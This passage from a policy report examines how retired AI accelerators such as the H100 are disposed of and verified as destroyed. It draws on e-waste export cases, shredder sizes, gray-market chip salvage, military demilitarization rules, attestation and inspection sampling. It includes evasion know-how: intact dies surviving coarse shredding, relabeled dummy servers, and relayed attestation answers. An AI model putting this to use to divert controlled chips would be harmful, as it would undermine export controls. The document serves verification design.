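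BAN reported in 2017 that the R2-certified company CompuCycle had been involved in sending a printer from Texas to Hong Kong. CompuCycle denied exporting it and told Resource Recycling (2017) that it had delivered 15 pallets of printers to a Fort Worth partner it had checked. The printer later went to Pakistan, according to Paben (2018). CompuCycle may well have done everything its certification required.

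Lingelbach's defense is persuasive about blame, but it weakens the case for relying on certificates. If honest recyclers often can't tell where their buyers send equipment, an owner can't learn it from the recyclers' paperwork either, and a chip that a dishonest buyer diverts is as hard to find as one that a recycler steals.

### Ten brokers and 10,000 containers

BAN's next big investigation, *Brokers of Shame*, relied much more on trade records. *Following the Smoke*, the press release that accompanied it in October 2025, names ten American companies that together "appear to have exported" more than 10,000 containers of possible electronic waste between January 2023 and February 2025. BAN valued the cargo at more than $1 billion. Most of it went to Malaysia. Eight of the ten companies had at least one plant certified to R2v3, the current version of R2.

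BAN reached these figures by combining customs data and bills of lading with GPS trackers in selected shipments and visits to sites in Asia. Its investigators watched workers load containers at recycling yards and matched the containers' identification numbers to arrivals at Malaysian ports. Some of the trackers were in devices that BAN had handed in through the electronics chain Best Buy, which says it audits its recycling partners and requires them to hold R2 or e-Stewards certification.

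Four of the ten companies replied to questions from the Associated Press, Ghosal (2025), in *The U.S is drowning Southeast Asia in a ‘hidden tsunami’*, reports:

- Semsotai said that it exports only working components for reuse, and accused BAN of bias.
- PPM Recycling said that it complies with all regulations and ships through certified partners.
- Greenland Resource said that it took the allegations seriously and was reviewing them.
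- Corporate eWaste Solutions said that it follows strict environmental standards, but that some details of where and how it handles materials are industrial secrets.

The other six did not respond. One of them, Attan Recycling, had denied shipping any electronic waste abroad when BAN named it in 2017.

SERI's chief of global standards, Mike Easterbrook, told Resource Recycling that under R2v3 the last certified plant in a chain is responsible for verifying where controlled material ends up. SERI would treat BAN's findings as a tip and look into them. California's toxic substances regulator was also reviewing the report. BAN did not accuse the companies of specific crimes.

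Semsotai's reply points to the main weakness of trade data. A bill of lading records only what the shipper declared, and BAN argues that many declarations were false because self-described electronics recyclers listed their cargo as "unwrought aluminum" or "new electronics". That suspicion is reasonable, but a customs code doesn't show whether the circuit boards in a container worked. BAN's totals average about 17 tonnes and $100,000 per container, and a load of that value could be good scrap or a mixture of scrap and reusable parts. Trackers confirm the routes of a few items but not the contents of the other 10,000 containers.

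The figure of eight in ten can't be generalized to all certified recyclers, because BAN chose the ten companies on suspicion. R2v3 also certifies individual plants, so a company can hold a certificate for one site and ship from another. Still, a customer who looked up most of these companies would have found a valid certificate and had little reason to look further.

### Why exporting scrap can be legal on one side only

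Most of the exports that BAN calls illegal broke the law of the importing country. The Basel Convention, a 1989 treaty on hazardous waste, requires prior informed consent, meaning the exporting country must notify the importing country of a shipment and wait for its written agreement. For years exporters could avoid this by arguing that their electronic scrap was not hazardous. Amendments in force since January 2025 apply the consent rule to almost all electronic scrap, hazardous or not.

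According to the American Ceramic Society, the United States signed the Basel Convention in 1990 but never ratified it. Countries that belong to the convention may not trade controlled waste with one that doesn't, unless a separate agreement covers the trade. US federal rules require notice and consent for only a few types of electronic scrap, such as cathode-ray tubes and certain hazardous batteries. An American recycler can therefore ship a container of broken circuit boards without breaking federal law, while the company that receives it in Malaysia commits an offense by importing it.

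The gap in the law also explains why prosecutors charged Total Reclaim's owners with fraud, for lying to customers who had paid them not to export. A recycler that had made no such promise would have been much harder to convict.

Malaysia has had to do much of the enforcement itself. It began seizing containers in May 2024, and in June 2025 it confiscated electronic waste worth $118 million in raids across the country. By October 2025 it treated imports of electronic scrap as contrary to national policy and had raised the maximum fine to 10 million ringgit, about $2.4 million, with the possibility of prison. Thailand seized 238 tons of American scrap at Bangkok's port in May 2025. These seizures suggest that the rules are being enforced, but also that a great deal of scrap was still reaching port.

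Chip controls mainly cover working accelerators, while the Basel waste rules mainly cover dead ones. A seller who wants to avoid the waste rules therefore has a reason to describe broken modules as working, and a smuggler has a reason to describe working modules as scrap. Customs officers can check these descriptions only by opening the box and, if a module looks intact, plugging it in.

The consent rule could at least leave a record of some destroyed accelerators. If an American plant sends shredded boards to a smelter in a Basel Convention country, the two governments may have to approve the shipment under a separate agreement. But the documents for such a shipment list the type and quantity of waste, not serial numbers.

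### What carries over to accelerators

None of these cases involves accelerators. One likely reason is that few have reached disposal. *AI servers reshape ITAD sector, recyclers brace for new wave* (Snowden, 2026) described AI servers in March 2026 as only beginning to approach the end of their lives, so contractors have had few chances to falsify their disposal and owners have had little time to find out. Prosecutors have charged people with smuggling accelerators, but that is a different offense from falsely certifying their destruction. The absence of accelerators from the disposal cases is weak evidence that contractors treat them any better than disks or phones.

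The use of unvetted subcontractors is probably the failure that applies most directly to AI accelerators. Morgan Stanley approved one company but its disks went to another, and CompuCycle's printer left the country after at least one more handover. Few recycling plants have the power supply, cooling and software to test an eight-accelerator server, so a general contractor will often want to pass it to a specialist. The owner may have checked the contractor thoroughly without ever having heard of the specialist. A contract can require the owner's approval for every firm that handles a whole module. Morgan Stanley's contract named the specialist, though, and that didn't prevent the substitution, so somebody also has to read the paperwork when it arrives.

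Serial numbers can also go unreconciled when accelerators are destroyed, but accelerators are easier to check. Apple had to track more than half a million devices to discover its losses, while one person can check a batch of 64 modules by hand. One precaution, given what happened with the Weehawken drives, is for the owner and contractor to agree in advance which number to record. A module may have the manufacturer's serial number, the server maker's part label and the owner's asset tag, and after shredding it is too late to find out which one the contractor scanned.

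Accelerators differ most from other discarded electronics in the profit from cheating. Total Reclaim saved or earned more than $3.6 million by exporting 3,800 tonnes of monitors over seven years, or about a dollar per kilogram. At HOBI's resale prices of $15,000 to $20,000, a thief could make the same amount from 180 to 240 H100s, which would weigh less than half a tonne and fit in a van. The 64 modules on the invented certificate would be worth about as much as ten of the containers in BAN's report.

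This high value also offers some protection. An owner who can sell a working H100 for $15,000 usually will, and a contractor with a share of the proceeds can make good money honestly. Owners also watch expensive equipment more closely than old monitors. The danger is greatest for working modules that the owner has ordered destroyed. Apple's phones were in much the same position, since even broken ones were valuable to repairers.

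A larger problem is that most of the ways in which these frauds came to light would not work for accelerators.

| Case | What exposed the problem | Would it expose a missing accelerator? |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley's disks | A buyer found customer data | No, because a module normally holds none |
| Weehawken servers | The owner compared serial numbers with the certificate | Yes, unless the contractor copied the owner's list |
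| Apple's phones | The phones connected to cellular networks | Only if the chip reported its identity or location |
| Total Reclaim's monitors | Trackers hidden in the equipment | Possibly, if the tracker could send a signal |

The consultant in Oklahoma contacted Morgan Stanley because the disks still held its customers' data. Someone who buys a stolen H100 will find nothing on it that identifies a victim, and has no reason to call the previous owner. Apple could search for its phones because every phone identifies itself when it connects to the network. An accelerator can run for years in a private data center without contacting its manufacturer, though the location checks that Congress was considering in late 2026 could change this for exported chips.

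The penalties would also be smaller, because most of Morgan Stanley's $163 million resulted from the exposure of personal data. Apple recovered nothing through the court, even though it had serial numbers and auditors, and its contractor admitted the devices were gone.

Trackers are the most promising method on the list, and they cost an owner less than an outside inspector, because an owner who has already decided to shred 64 modules loses only the trackers. Suppose the owner hides trackers in five of them and a worker at the plant steals four modules at random. The chance that at least one stolen module has a tracker is about 28 percent. If the worker does the same with ten such lots, the chance rises to about 96 percent. The trackers would have to be small enough to escape notice and able to transmit from beside a large metal heat sink, and a careful thief would take each module apart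 before moving it. The test would also detect only theft before shredding. If a tracker stops transmitting inside the plant, it may have been shredded with its module, or a worker may have found it and shredded it alone.

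## What must be broken before a chip counts as destroyed

Whether shredding an accelerator module counts as destroying it depends on which parts the blades hit and why the module is being destroyed. A bank needs its data to be unrecoverable, a chip designer may want to hide its circuits, and a government enforcing export controls needs the accelerator never to run again. The government's goal requires breaking the die, because a skilled workshop can replace almost everything else on the module, including the power circuitry, the firmware chip and the board itself.

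### From erased firmware to the smelter

| Method | What stops working | What remains usable | Can someone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the firmware | The module no longer starts | Die, memory and board | Yes, by writing the firmware back |
| Revoke the device identity or end software support | Online services that check identity, and future updates | The whole module | Yes, if the manufacturer relents, and the chip can run offline anyway |
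| Remove the package from its board | The module | Die and memory | Yes, by soldering the package to another board |
| Crush or drill the module | Whatever the press or drill hits | Possibly the whole package | Only if the die is intact |
| Shred | The board and most dies | Any die the blades miss | Only for a die that comes out whole |
| Smelt | Everything | Copper, gold and other metals | No |

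If a module's identity were revoked, services that check identities would reject it, but the die would still do arithmetic. A buyer who kept the module in a private data center with an old copy of the driver might not notice the change. Ending software support would also hurt every honest owner of the same model.

Unsoldering the package ruins the module as a product, but the package holds both the die and its memory, so it is the part a buyer barred from purchasing the chip would want most.

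Crushing and drilling destroy a chip if they hit the die. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5060 Ti survives car crash after being bent in half* describes a gaming graphics card whose cooler was beyond repair after the crash. The card's circuit board is short, so the bend barely reached it, and the card still started up on a technician's bench. Resoldering one memory chip restored its full performance. An accelerator module is a heavier assembly, but a press that flattened one end of it could also leave the package intact.

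Smelting is the only heat treatment that reliably destroys the die. NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026) accepts incineration above 500°C for solid-state storage, but silicon melts at about 1,414°C, so an incinerator could leave whole dies in the ash. They would probably no longer work, because the heat would damage their wiring, but an inspector couldn't confirm that by looking. A copper smelter also runs somewhat below silicon's melting point, but its molten bath breaks the die down chemically.

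The manual has the same loophole as NIST's definition of "destroy". For ordinary volatile memory it requires only an hour without power, so leaving the accelerator unpowered for an hour and destroying its firmware chip would meet the data requirement while leaving the die working.

### An H100 die in a 50-millimeter shredder

Nvidia lists the H100's die at 814 square millimeters. HotHardware's *NVIDIA H100 Hopper GPU With 80GB HBM3 Gets Pictured* reports an independent measurement of about 823 from a photograph, and attributes the difference to the thin borders between dies on the wafer. A square die of 814 square millimeters would be about 28.5 millimeters on each side and 40 from corner to corner.

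A first-stage shredder for electronic scrap may leave pieces 50 to 100 millimeters across, and many hard drive shredders cut strips roughly 20 to 40 millimeters wide. Recyclers choose a size that lets magnets and sorting machines separate the metals, or one that a smelter will accept, and neither purpose requires breaking the silicon.

The table shows how the size affects the chance that a shredder's cuts would miss a die completely, if the shredder cuts boards into squares and each die lies at a random position and angle.

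| Size of the pieces | Chance that the cuts miss a die | Uncut dies in a lot of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mm | 41% | 26 |
| 50 mm | 8% | 5 |
| 40 mm | 1.6% | 1 |
| 20 mm | 0 | 0 |
| 2 mm | 0 | 0 |

The table probably overstates how many dies survive. Real shredders tear and bend boards as well as cut them, and silicon is brittle, so many of the uncut dies would crack. Many machines also use a screen, a plate with holes that holds back pieces until they are small enough to fall through. But a bare die is less than a millimeter thick, and one that came loose could slip edgewise through a 30-millimeter hole. Nobody seems to have published a test that ran accelerator modules through a recycling shredder and counted the intact dies.

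The 2-millimeter limit is meant for destroying data. SEM, a shredder manufacturer, quotes NSA guidance that shredding alone does not sanitize solid-state memory unless the pieces are 2 millimeters or smaller. The NSA's 2026 manual no longer gives a size for solid-state devices and refers users to a list of approved machines. It still accepts pieces of up to 50 millimeters for old monitors with images burned into the screen, and a piece that size could hold an entire H100 die. "Shredded to NSA standards" therefore means little unless the contractor also specifies which type of equipment the standard covers.

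Shredding to 2 millimeters would turn the die into at least 204 pieces. Shredding this finely makes sense for a flash chip, because even a small fragment can hold a lot of readable data, but a fragment of a processor can't compute. Manufacturers sell chips with faulty sections switched off, and Nvidia disables some of the H100's processing units, but they do this on an intact die. A crack across the die severs a huge number of wires, most of them too fine to rejoin.

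A 20-millimeter shredder should therefore be enough to stop an H100 from computing, but it would not satisfy a strict data rule and would leave some of the memory intact. Each of the five working memory stacks on an 80-gigabyte H100 measures roughly 10 by 11 millimeters. Under the same assumptions, the cuts would miss about 11 percent of the stacks, or 36 of the 320 in a lot of 64 modules. Intact stacks matter much less than a whole die, because detaching one and mounting it on another processor would be very difficult. But a certificate that lists only "shred" as the technique omits the shred size, which determines how much survived.

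### Working chips on dead boards

A module that no longer starts is not necessarily destroyed, because its die may still work. Most of an H100 module's area is power circuitry, according to HotHardware, and the chip can draw up to 700 watts. If one of those power components fails, the module won't start.

*The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025), by the hardware outlet Gamers Nexus, documents visits to independent repair shops in China that make a living partly by salvaging chips from the dead boards of banned GPUs. Some shops rebuild the cards with more memory than Nvidia's official versions. One person the reporters met thought it was no big deal to unsolder a GPU and renew its solder connections. Gamers Nexus describes the shops as ordinary repair businesses that sometimes handle export-controlled GPUs, rather than as part of a smuggling ring.

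The reporters also spoke to a Chinese national in the United States who buys graphics cards, removes the GPUs and ships them to Chinese companies, violating US export law. A customs officer looking for server modules could easily overlook a small box of loose chips.

Some of this trade involves gaming cards. TechPowerUp describes workers moving the GPU and memory chips from an RTX 4090 to a new Chinese-made board with a slimmer cooler, so that more cards fit in an AI server. The bare boards and old coolers then reach the resale market in large numbers. An accelerator package has its memory built in, which leaves fewer parts to move, but it needs a board made for that package. That board can come from a module with a dead die, so two failed modules, one with a bad board and the other with a bad chip, can in principle be combined into one that works.

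Workshops in Shenzhen do repair data center models, charging up to $2,800 per card, according to Notebookcheck's *Gray-market repairs for banned Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs surge in China*. That is more than the $2,500 at which ServerNews valued a used A100 in the American listing. But an eight-GPU server sells for $82,000 on the black market in China, or about $10,000 per A100, so even the most expensive repair can be profitable.

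Nobody knows how many discarded modules contain a working chip. If one in three did, a data center with 4,500 permanent failures a year would discard 1,500 working chips, enough for 187 servers. The risk is greatest for modules that are out of warranty and go to a scrap dealer. Their owners are also the least likely to pay for careful destruction, because they believe the modules are already broken.

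### How scrap reached a Navy helicopter

The US military has already had trouble with discarded parts that came back into use. At a November 2011 hearing, Senator Carl Levin said that a group of large defense contractors and their testing companies had found 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeits over two years, covering about a million parts (Senate Armed Services Committee, *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts*, 2012). Investigators traced about 100 of the cases back through the supply chain, and more than 70 percent of those led to China.

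"Counterfeit" here includes genuine used parts made to look new. Levin explained that much of the raw material was electronic waste from the United States and other countries. Workers in Chinese cities took boards apart by hand, washed the components, sanded off the markings and printed new ones. One such part, in the ice detection system of a Navy P-8A aircraft, fell out of its socket, and the manufacturer then found signs that dozens of others from the same lot were also used.

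In another case, transistors discarded as scrap returned to service because nobody had broken them. A Massachusetts company sent 72 pounds of surplus stock as "e-scrap" to Technology Conservation Group, a recycler and parts distributor. The firm found the transistors in what looked like their original packaging and sold them as new. They ended up in night-vision and targeting units for Navy helicopters, one of which went to a ship in the Pacific. Investigators traced the transistors back through California and Britain to a supplier in Shenzhen, so they were already suspect when the Massachusetts company discarded them.

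The committee published its findings in May 2012 as *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain*. Drawing on their experience in the defense and computer industries, Burger, Livingston and Sharpe (2015) wrote in *Electronic Waste Rules Could Help Thwart Flow of Counterfeit Parts* that the counterfeiting problem was still growing three years later. They wanted tighter rules on electronic waste.

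These were mostly small, cheap components. An accelerator package is much harder to remove and reuse, but it is worth thousands of dollars, enough to pay for a lot of skilled labor. Reliability also matters less for accelerators. The chipmaker Xilinx told the committee that a salvaged part may work at first, but that nobody can easily predict how long it will last. That uncertainty is unacceptable in an aircraft, but engineers running an AI cluster already expect failures and restart jobs when they happen, so a salvaged chip that lasts a year may be worth having.

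### What military and export rules count as scrap

The US military's detailed rules for disposing of sensitive equipment cover only its own property, but they are a useful model because they deal with function as well as data. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 4160.28, Volume 2* (2022) defines demilitarization as eliminating an item's functional capabilities and its military design features. It applies to broken equipment, such as a dead board, as well as working equipment.

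The manual assigns each item a letter code, and several of these codes would give different results for an accelerator:

- **Code C** requires destroying only an item's key points, the parts without which nobody can restore it. On an accelerator module, that would be the package.
- **Code D** requires destroying the whole item so that nobody can repair it or learn its design. If no technically knowledgeable person is available to judge how much damage is enough, staff must reduce the item to scrap.
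- **Code E** is for items that need a particular method, such as melting, or a maximum size for the remains. The manual's example of a size is 1 millimeter.
- **Code Q** covers items on the Commerce Control List, the government's list of civilian goods under export control. Staff must mutilate the more sensitive ones "to the point of scrap" everywhere, but the less sensitive ones only outside the United States.

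A military-owned H100 would probably get code Q, because it is a commercial product with its own entry on the control list. A second code, based on the reasons for the export control, would then determine whether staff at an American base had to destroy it. If the H100 got the less sensitive value for that second code, the base could dispose of it intact, subject to trade controls.

The code D rule for electronics sets no particle size. The Defense Demilitarization Program Office's *Defense Demilitarization Procedural Guidance* (2022) tells staff to cut, burn, break or crush military electronics "to preclude restoration for further use". It is much more specific about older technology. A torch cut through a machine gun must remove at least half an inch of metal, and pieces of camouflage netting may be no bigger than 4 by 4 inches.

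The manual has stricter witness requirements than any commercial standard in this field. The person who signs the certificate must have carried out the destruction or watched it. A government employee, generally of a higher rank, must also verify the destruction, and may inspect the remains instead of watching only if the chain of custody is unbroken. Signing a false certificate is a felony. These rules are close to what advocates of witnessed destruction want for accelerators, except that under the manual the government is checking the destruction of its own property.

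Export law is less clear about when a broken accelerator stops counting as one. Under *Part 770*, the official interpretations of export rules published by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an exporter who ships parts or equipment as scrap should still describe them in enough detail to identify their control list entry, so writing "scrap" on the form doesn't by itself exempt them. If the goods are loose in bulk, a customs officer may ask for bills of sale or letters that show whether they are scrap or usable parts.

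Under another interpretation in the same document, most military goods become scrap only when mangling, crushing or cutting has made them useless "beyond the possibility of restoration to their original identity". They then move from the State Department's control to the Commerce Department's, so export rules can still apply. The Department of Defense similarly warns its staff that scrap may not be exempt, because the material in it may itself be controlled.

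Neither interpretation mentions accelerators. If BIS applied the weapons test to them, an H100 with a cracked die would count as scrap, but one with a burned-out power circuit would not. An exporter with a container of dead but intact modules would be wise to ask BIS before shipping, since a repair shop at the destination might restore some of them. A container of fragments with no intact dies poses much less risk, though the exporter would need evidence of how finely the plant had shredded the modules.

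### Metal recovery and the price of breaking every die

Recyclers lose some metal when they shred finely, because gold and copper end up in dust and in piles meant for other materials. For accelerators, this loss is small compared with the resale value of an intact module. If scrap modules fetch $25 a kilogram, five times the figure assumed earlier for whole servers, a two-kilogram module would be worth $50 as scrap. Losing a fifth of that value to fine shredding would cost $10 a module, or $640 for the lot of 64. A single H100 left intact could sell for more than 20 times that total.

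The contractor has better reasons than the owner to prefer coarse shredding. Shredding to 2-millimeter particles is much slower, wears blades faster, and may require workers to remove the heavy heat sinks first. A contractor that already owns a large recycling shredder would also have to buy another machine or send the modules elsewhere.

Cracking the die before shredding would avoid most of this expense. A worker could remove the heat sink, break the die in a press and send the rest of the module to the ordinary recycling line. At five minutes a module, the lot would take about five and a half hours, and labor at $50 an hour would come to roughly $4 a module. The smelter would receive nearly the same metal as before, and an inspector could check each broken die while it was still attached to a module with a readable serial number.

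Destruction methods designed to protect secrets make it hard to tell which device the debris came from. The NSA tells staff to remove labels and markings from most storage devices before destroying them, and to mix the debris afterward. Under the military's guidance on electronics, the remains should also be unidentifiable. Both practices make sense for hiding information, but they mean that someone has to record the serial number before destruction begins.

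### Switching a chip off permanently

An electronic method could in theory replace the press and the shredder. Chipmakers can build a die with tiny fuses that can't be reset once blown. If blowing one permanently stopped the processor, an owner could retire a module with a command and send it to the recycler whole.

If the module's firmware checked such a fuse, a workshop might get around it by altering the firmware. Building the check into the die's circuitry would make this much harder, because bypassing it would require altering the silicon itself, which is far beyond an ordinary repair shop. OpenTitan, an open-source design for small security chips, includes a permanent "scrap" state in which the chip runs no programs but can still report its state. It is unclear whether any accelerator maker offers its customers something similar.

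Nvidia has publicly opposed the closest equivalent, a kill switch. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that the company's GPUs do not and should not have kill switches, because hackers could exploit them. That objection is strongest against a switch that someone else can trigger remotely, because a fault or an attack could then destroy a working cluster. A switch that required the owner to connect a device to the module by hand would be safer, and useful only at the end of the chip's life.

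Even a well-designed switch would make inspection harder, because a disabled H100 looks exactly like a working one. An inspector would have to plug it in or trust a reading from the chip, whereas anyone can see a cracked die. A module must also power on to receive the command, and many that reach a disposal contractor no longer do. A repair shop may be able to revive some of these, so a worker would still have to break their dies by hand.

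## Whether a destroyed chip can be matched to its record

A registry entry that lists a particular H100 as destroyed is only as reliable as the evidence that this H100, and not some other board, went into the shredder. Nobody looking at a bin of fragments can tell whether they came from 64 registered modules or from 64 dead boards that a worker bought for scrap. Someone therefore has to identify each chip while it is still whole and make sure that nobody swaps it before it is shredded.

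Identifying a module and keeping it secure until it is destroyed are separate tasks, and either can fail even if the other succeeds. If a module is correctly identified on Monday but sits on an open shelf until it is shredded on Thursday, someone could swap it before then. An unbroken seal does not help if the crate already held replicas when someone sealed it. Cracking the die in a press before shredding leaves a readable serial number beside the broken die, but that only helps if the label belongs to the die.

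### Labels, serial numbers and keys in the silicon

Every Nvidia GPU has a sticker with a printed serial number and a bar code, according to Nvidia's guide to finding these numbers (2023). A worker can scan the bar code in seconds, even on a dead module. The sticker protects against honest mistakes, such as counting the same module twice, but offers little protection against fraud, since anyone can print a sticker or peel one off.

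Software can read a serial number from the module. Documentation for Nvidia's management program, nvidia-smi, describes this number as unique, immutable and identical to the one on the label. The program also reports a second identifier, the UUID, which matches no physical label. Several GPUs on one board may share a board serial number, so a registry would ideally list both the serial number and the UUID.

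Comparing the number shown by the software with the one on the sticker catches a label that someone has moved. But whoever controls the server can alter the software to display any number. A workshop that can rebuild boards might also be able to rewrite or replace the module's own copy of the number, which is stored in the InfoROM.

A secret key in the die is much harder to fake. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that Nvidia burns a unique key into fuses on each H100 during manufacture, and that only one security processor on the chip can use it. To check the chip's identity, a verifier sends it a random number. The chip returns a report containing that number, signed with another key derived from its built-in identity, and a chain of certificates links the signature to Nvidia. The number changes every time, so a forger can't replay an old report.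 If a repair shop moves the package to a different board, the key moves with it, but the label stays on the old board.

Stealing the key would probably mean opening the package and probing the silicon. Nvidia doesn't claim that its security design resists such attacks, but Gu and colleagues consider them difficult and very likely to ruin the chip. Nvidia publishes few details, so Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct much of the system from experiments and patents, and outsiders can't fully check how well it protects the key.

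The signed check also doesn't establish where the machine is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. A dishonest plant could put a replica in its test server, forward the inspector's question over the network to the real H100, running elsewhere, and get a genuine answer back. To prevent this, inspectors would have to bring their own test machine and keep it off the network.

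The check also depends on trusting Nvidia, since anyone with the company's signing keys could vouch for chips that don't exist. An American cloud company may accept that risk, but China might not if the check were part of a treaty. Researchers are working on identities that don't need a manufacturer's key. The topology paper uses tiny timing differences between individual GPUs, and Ansari discusses circuits called physical unclonable functions, which turn random manufacturing variations into a kind of fingerprint for each chip. Ansari notes that these circuits still need research on security and feasibility.

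A more immediate problem is that Nvidia introduced this system with the H100's generation, so it doesn't cover the A100s that owners are retiring now. An inspector would probably have to rely on serial numbers for those.

### Why a dead module can't answer

A chip needs more than an intact key to produce a signed report. When an H100 starts, a small security processor boots first and checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware the driver sends. A second processor then runs this firmware and opens a protected session with the driver. A third apparently writes and signs the report. Nvidia's system also works only with a server processor that has matching security features, so the plant needs a suitable server as well as a working module.

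A burned-out power component, corrupted firmware or a bad connection can stop this sequence even when the die still works. The inspector then gets no response, as they would from a replica with no chip inside.

The best identity check available works only on modules that start, but owners usually sell the modules that still work and shred the failed ones. In a lot of 64 where 40 don't start, the check can cover only the other 24.

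The owner can reduce the problem by running the signed check regularly while the modules are in service. With monthly checks, a module that fails has a signed record at most about a month old. The technician who removes the module can scan its label and put the module straight into a numbered, sealed bag. At the plant, an inspector can take off the heat sink to see whether the package is there. For a few modules picked at random, a repair specialist could move the package to a working board and try the electronic check again, but doing this for the whole lot would cost too much. For the rest, the registry should at least show that someone closed the record based on a label.

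### Dummy servers with real labels

A criminal case over new servers shows the risk of inspecting servers by counting labeled boxes. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro Computer with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers, supposedly for its own use, and many of them went on to China in unmarked boxes.

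When the manufacturer's compliance staff wanted to see the servers, the defendants allegedly filled the buyer's storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas, including a warehouse that the manufacturer audited in August 2025. Before a later inspection by the US Commerce Department, one defendant and a broker allegedly moved labels and serial number stickers onto some of the same replicas and their boxes.

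The inspections had other weak points that a better label would not have fixed. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which draws on the indictment, describes allegations that one defendant helped control auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data center space.

Most of these are still allegations. One defendant, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Super Micro's co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant has not appeared in court. The company is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

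The case involved storage rather than disposal, but the same trick would work better at a shredder. Investigators can return to a warehouse and open the boxes, but shredding the replicas destroys the proof that they were replicas and leaves the real servers with destruction records that look genuine.

Switching on a few machines would have exposed replicas on this scale. Even if only half the servers in a warehouse were dummies, an inspector who tried to start five at random would have about a 97 percent chance of finding at least one. Surveillance video also recorded the relabeling, and prosecutors later published stills from it, but such video helps inspectors only if they get to see it.

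### From intake to the registry

No single check covers both identity and custody, so a sound procedure would combine several. Baker's inspections and the MIRI draft treaty contain parts of such a procedure. A fuller version might have six steps.

| Step | Deception it catches | Deception it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signed electronic check at intake | Replicas and moved labels | Swaps among dead modules, and answers relayed from elsewhere |
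| Sealed transport | Someone opening a crate on the way | A swap before sealing, or an insider who replaces the seal |
| Random inspection at the plant | Bulk diversion | Theft of a few modules, or any theft after the inspection |
| Filmed destruction | A worker taking a module off the line | Swaps out of view, and staged footage |
| Weight in against weight out | Whole modules missing from the shredder | Substitute boards of equal weight, and missing packages |
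| Registry entry | A "destroyed" chip that somebody later checks | Chips that nobody registered, or that nobody checks again |

The electronic check works best before technicians unplug the servers, while the modules still have power, cooling and a compatible machine. Software can then query all of them without anyone touching a label. An owner who only worries about the contractor can run the check alone, but an inspector has to supervise it if the owner might be cheating.

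Workers then pack the modules in crates with numbered seals, and the owner sends the seal numbers to the plant separately from the shipment. A seal should show if somebody opened the crate, though it won't stop a thief. Ansari argues that AI governance hardware in general should also aim to reveal tampering, because that is more realistic than making hardware nobody can tamper with. Nuclear inspectors have long used seals, and according to Baker, the International Atomic Energy Agency checked about 25,000 of them a year in 2019 and 2020.

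Once the crates arrive, an inspector draws serial numbers at random from the registry and asks to see those modules. Nobody at the plant should know the numbers beforehand, or a thief could avoid the chosen modules and steal others. Shredding should start as soon as the inspection ends, since any delay leaves more time to swap something.

A useful film shows each module in one continuous shot, with the heat sink off, from the scan of its label to its drop into the shredder. Someone other than the plant's managers should control the cameras, which should leave no blind spots like the ones in the Apple case. Sending an inspector costs more, but Avellar (2026) warns in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that remote video inspections are easier to stage than physical visits, and that a cheater could use AI to create a synthetic feed.

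Finally, the registry closes the record of each module for which the evidence agrees. A module that was on the intake list but never reached the shredder should be recorded as lost, even if the contractor insists that it must have been shredded. Each entry should keep the signed report, seal number, film and weights, so that investigators can find the weak point if the chip turns up later.

A plant manager who controls the seals, cameras and scales can still defeat most of the procedure with one decision.

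### Weighing the fragments

Weighing is cheap and doesn't depend on labels. Whatever goes into a shredder should come out as fragments and dust, apart from a little that stays in the machine. At two kilograms each, 64 modules weigh 128 kilograms. If dust, residue and the scales together make the result uncertain by 1 percent, or about 1.3 kilograms, a single missing module should barely be detectable.

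The same method is much less sensitive for a large batch. The 9,600 modules in the cluster listed on eBay would weigh 19.2 tonnes, so a 1 percent margin of error would be 192 kilograms, the weight of 96 modules. A plant that weighed the cluster only once at the start and once at the end could lose that many modules, enough for twelve servers, within the margin of error. It would do better to process 150 lots of 64 and empty the shredder after each one. Otherwise, leftover material would make one lot look light and the next one heavy, and a thief could blame it for any missing weight.

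Even careful weighing can miss the removal of a module's most valuable part, the package, because most of the module's weight is heat sink and board. If a package weighs 100 grams, taking the packages from four modules removes only 0.4 kilograms, or 0.3 percent of the lot. That difference is too small for weighing to reveal, so someone has to look at each module and check that its package is still there. Workers who remove heat sinks must also include them in the weighing, or the two weights won't match even when everyone is honest.

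### What a random sample can find

Inspectors who check only some of the modules can calculate their chance of discovering a theft:

**Chance of detection = 1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n)**

Here N is the number of modules that should be present, d is the number that are missing or fake, and n is the number the inspector checks. C(N, n) is the number of samples of n modules that an inspector could draw from N, and C(N − d, n) is the number of those samples that include only genuine modules. Dividing C(N − d, n) by C(N, n) gives the chance that the inspector notices nothing.

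If one of ten modules is missing and three of the ten are checked, there are 120 possible samples. Of these, 84 don't include the missing module, so the chance of detection is 1 − 84/120, or 30 percent.

If 96 modules are missing from the 9,600-module cluster, an inspector who checks 300 has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only eight are missing, the chance falls to about 22 percent.

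| Missing or fake | 300 checked | 960 checked | 3,000 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10% | 31% |
| 8 | 22% | 57% | 95% |
| 50 | 80% | 99% | Almost certain |
| 96 | 95% | Almost certain | Almost certain |

Sampling works well against bulk diversion because each additional missing module raises the chance that the inspector will find one. If 96 of 9,600 modules are missing, each check has a 1 percent chance of finding one, so an inspector who makes 300 checks will probably find at least one. If only eight are missing, the inspector will probably find none in 300 checks. To have a 95 percent chance of finding a single missing module, the inspector would have to check 9,120 of the 9,600.

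Repeating a small theft makes the thief more likely to be caught. A worker who takes eight modules from each of twelve such clusters has about a 95 percent chance of being caught at least once, the same as for taking 96 from one cluster. Someone who steals eight modules once and then leaves the job will probably not be caught.

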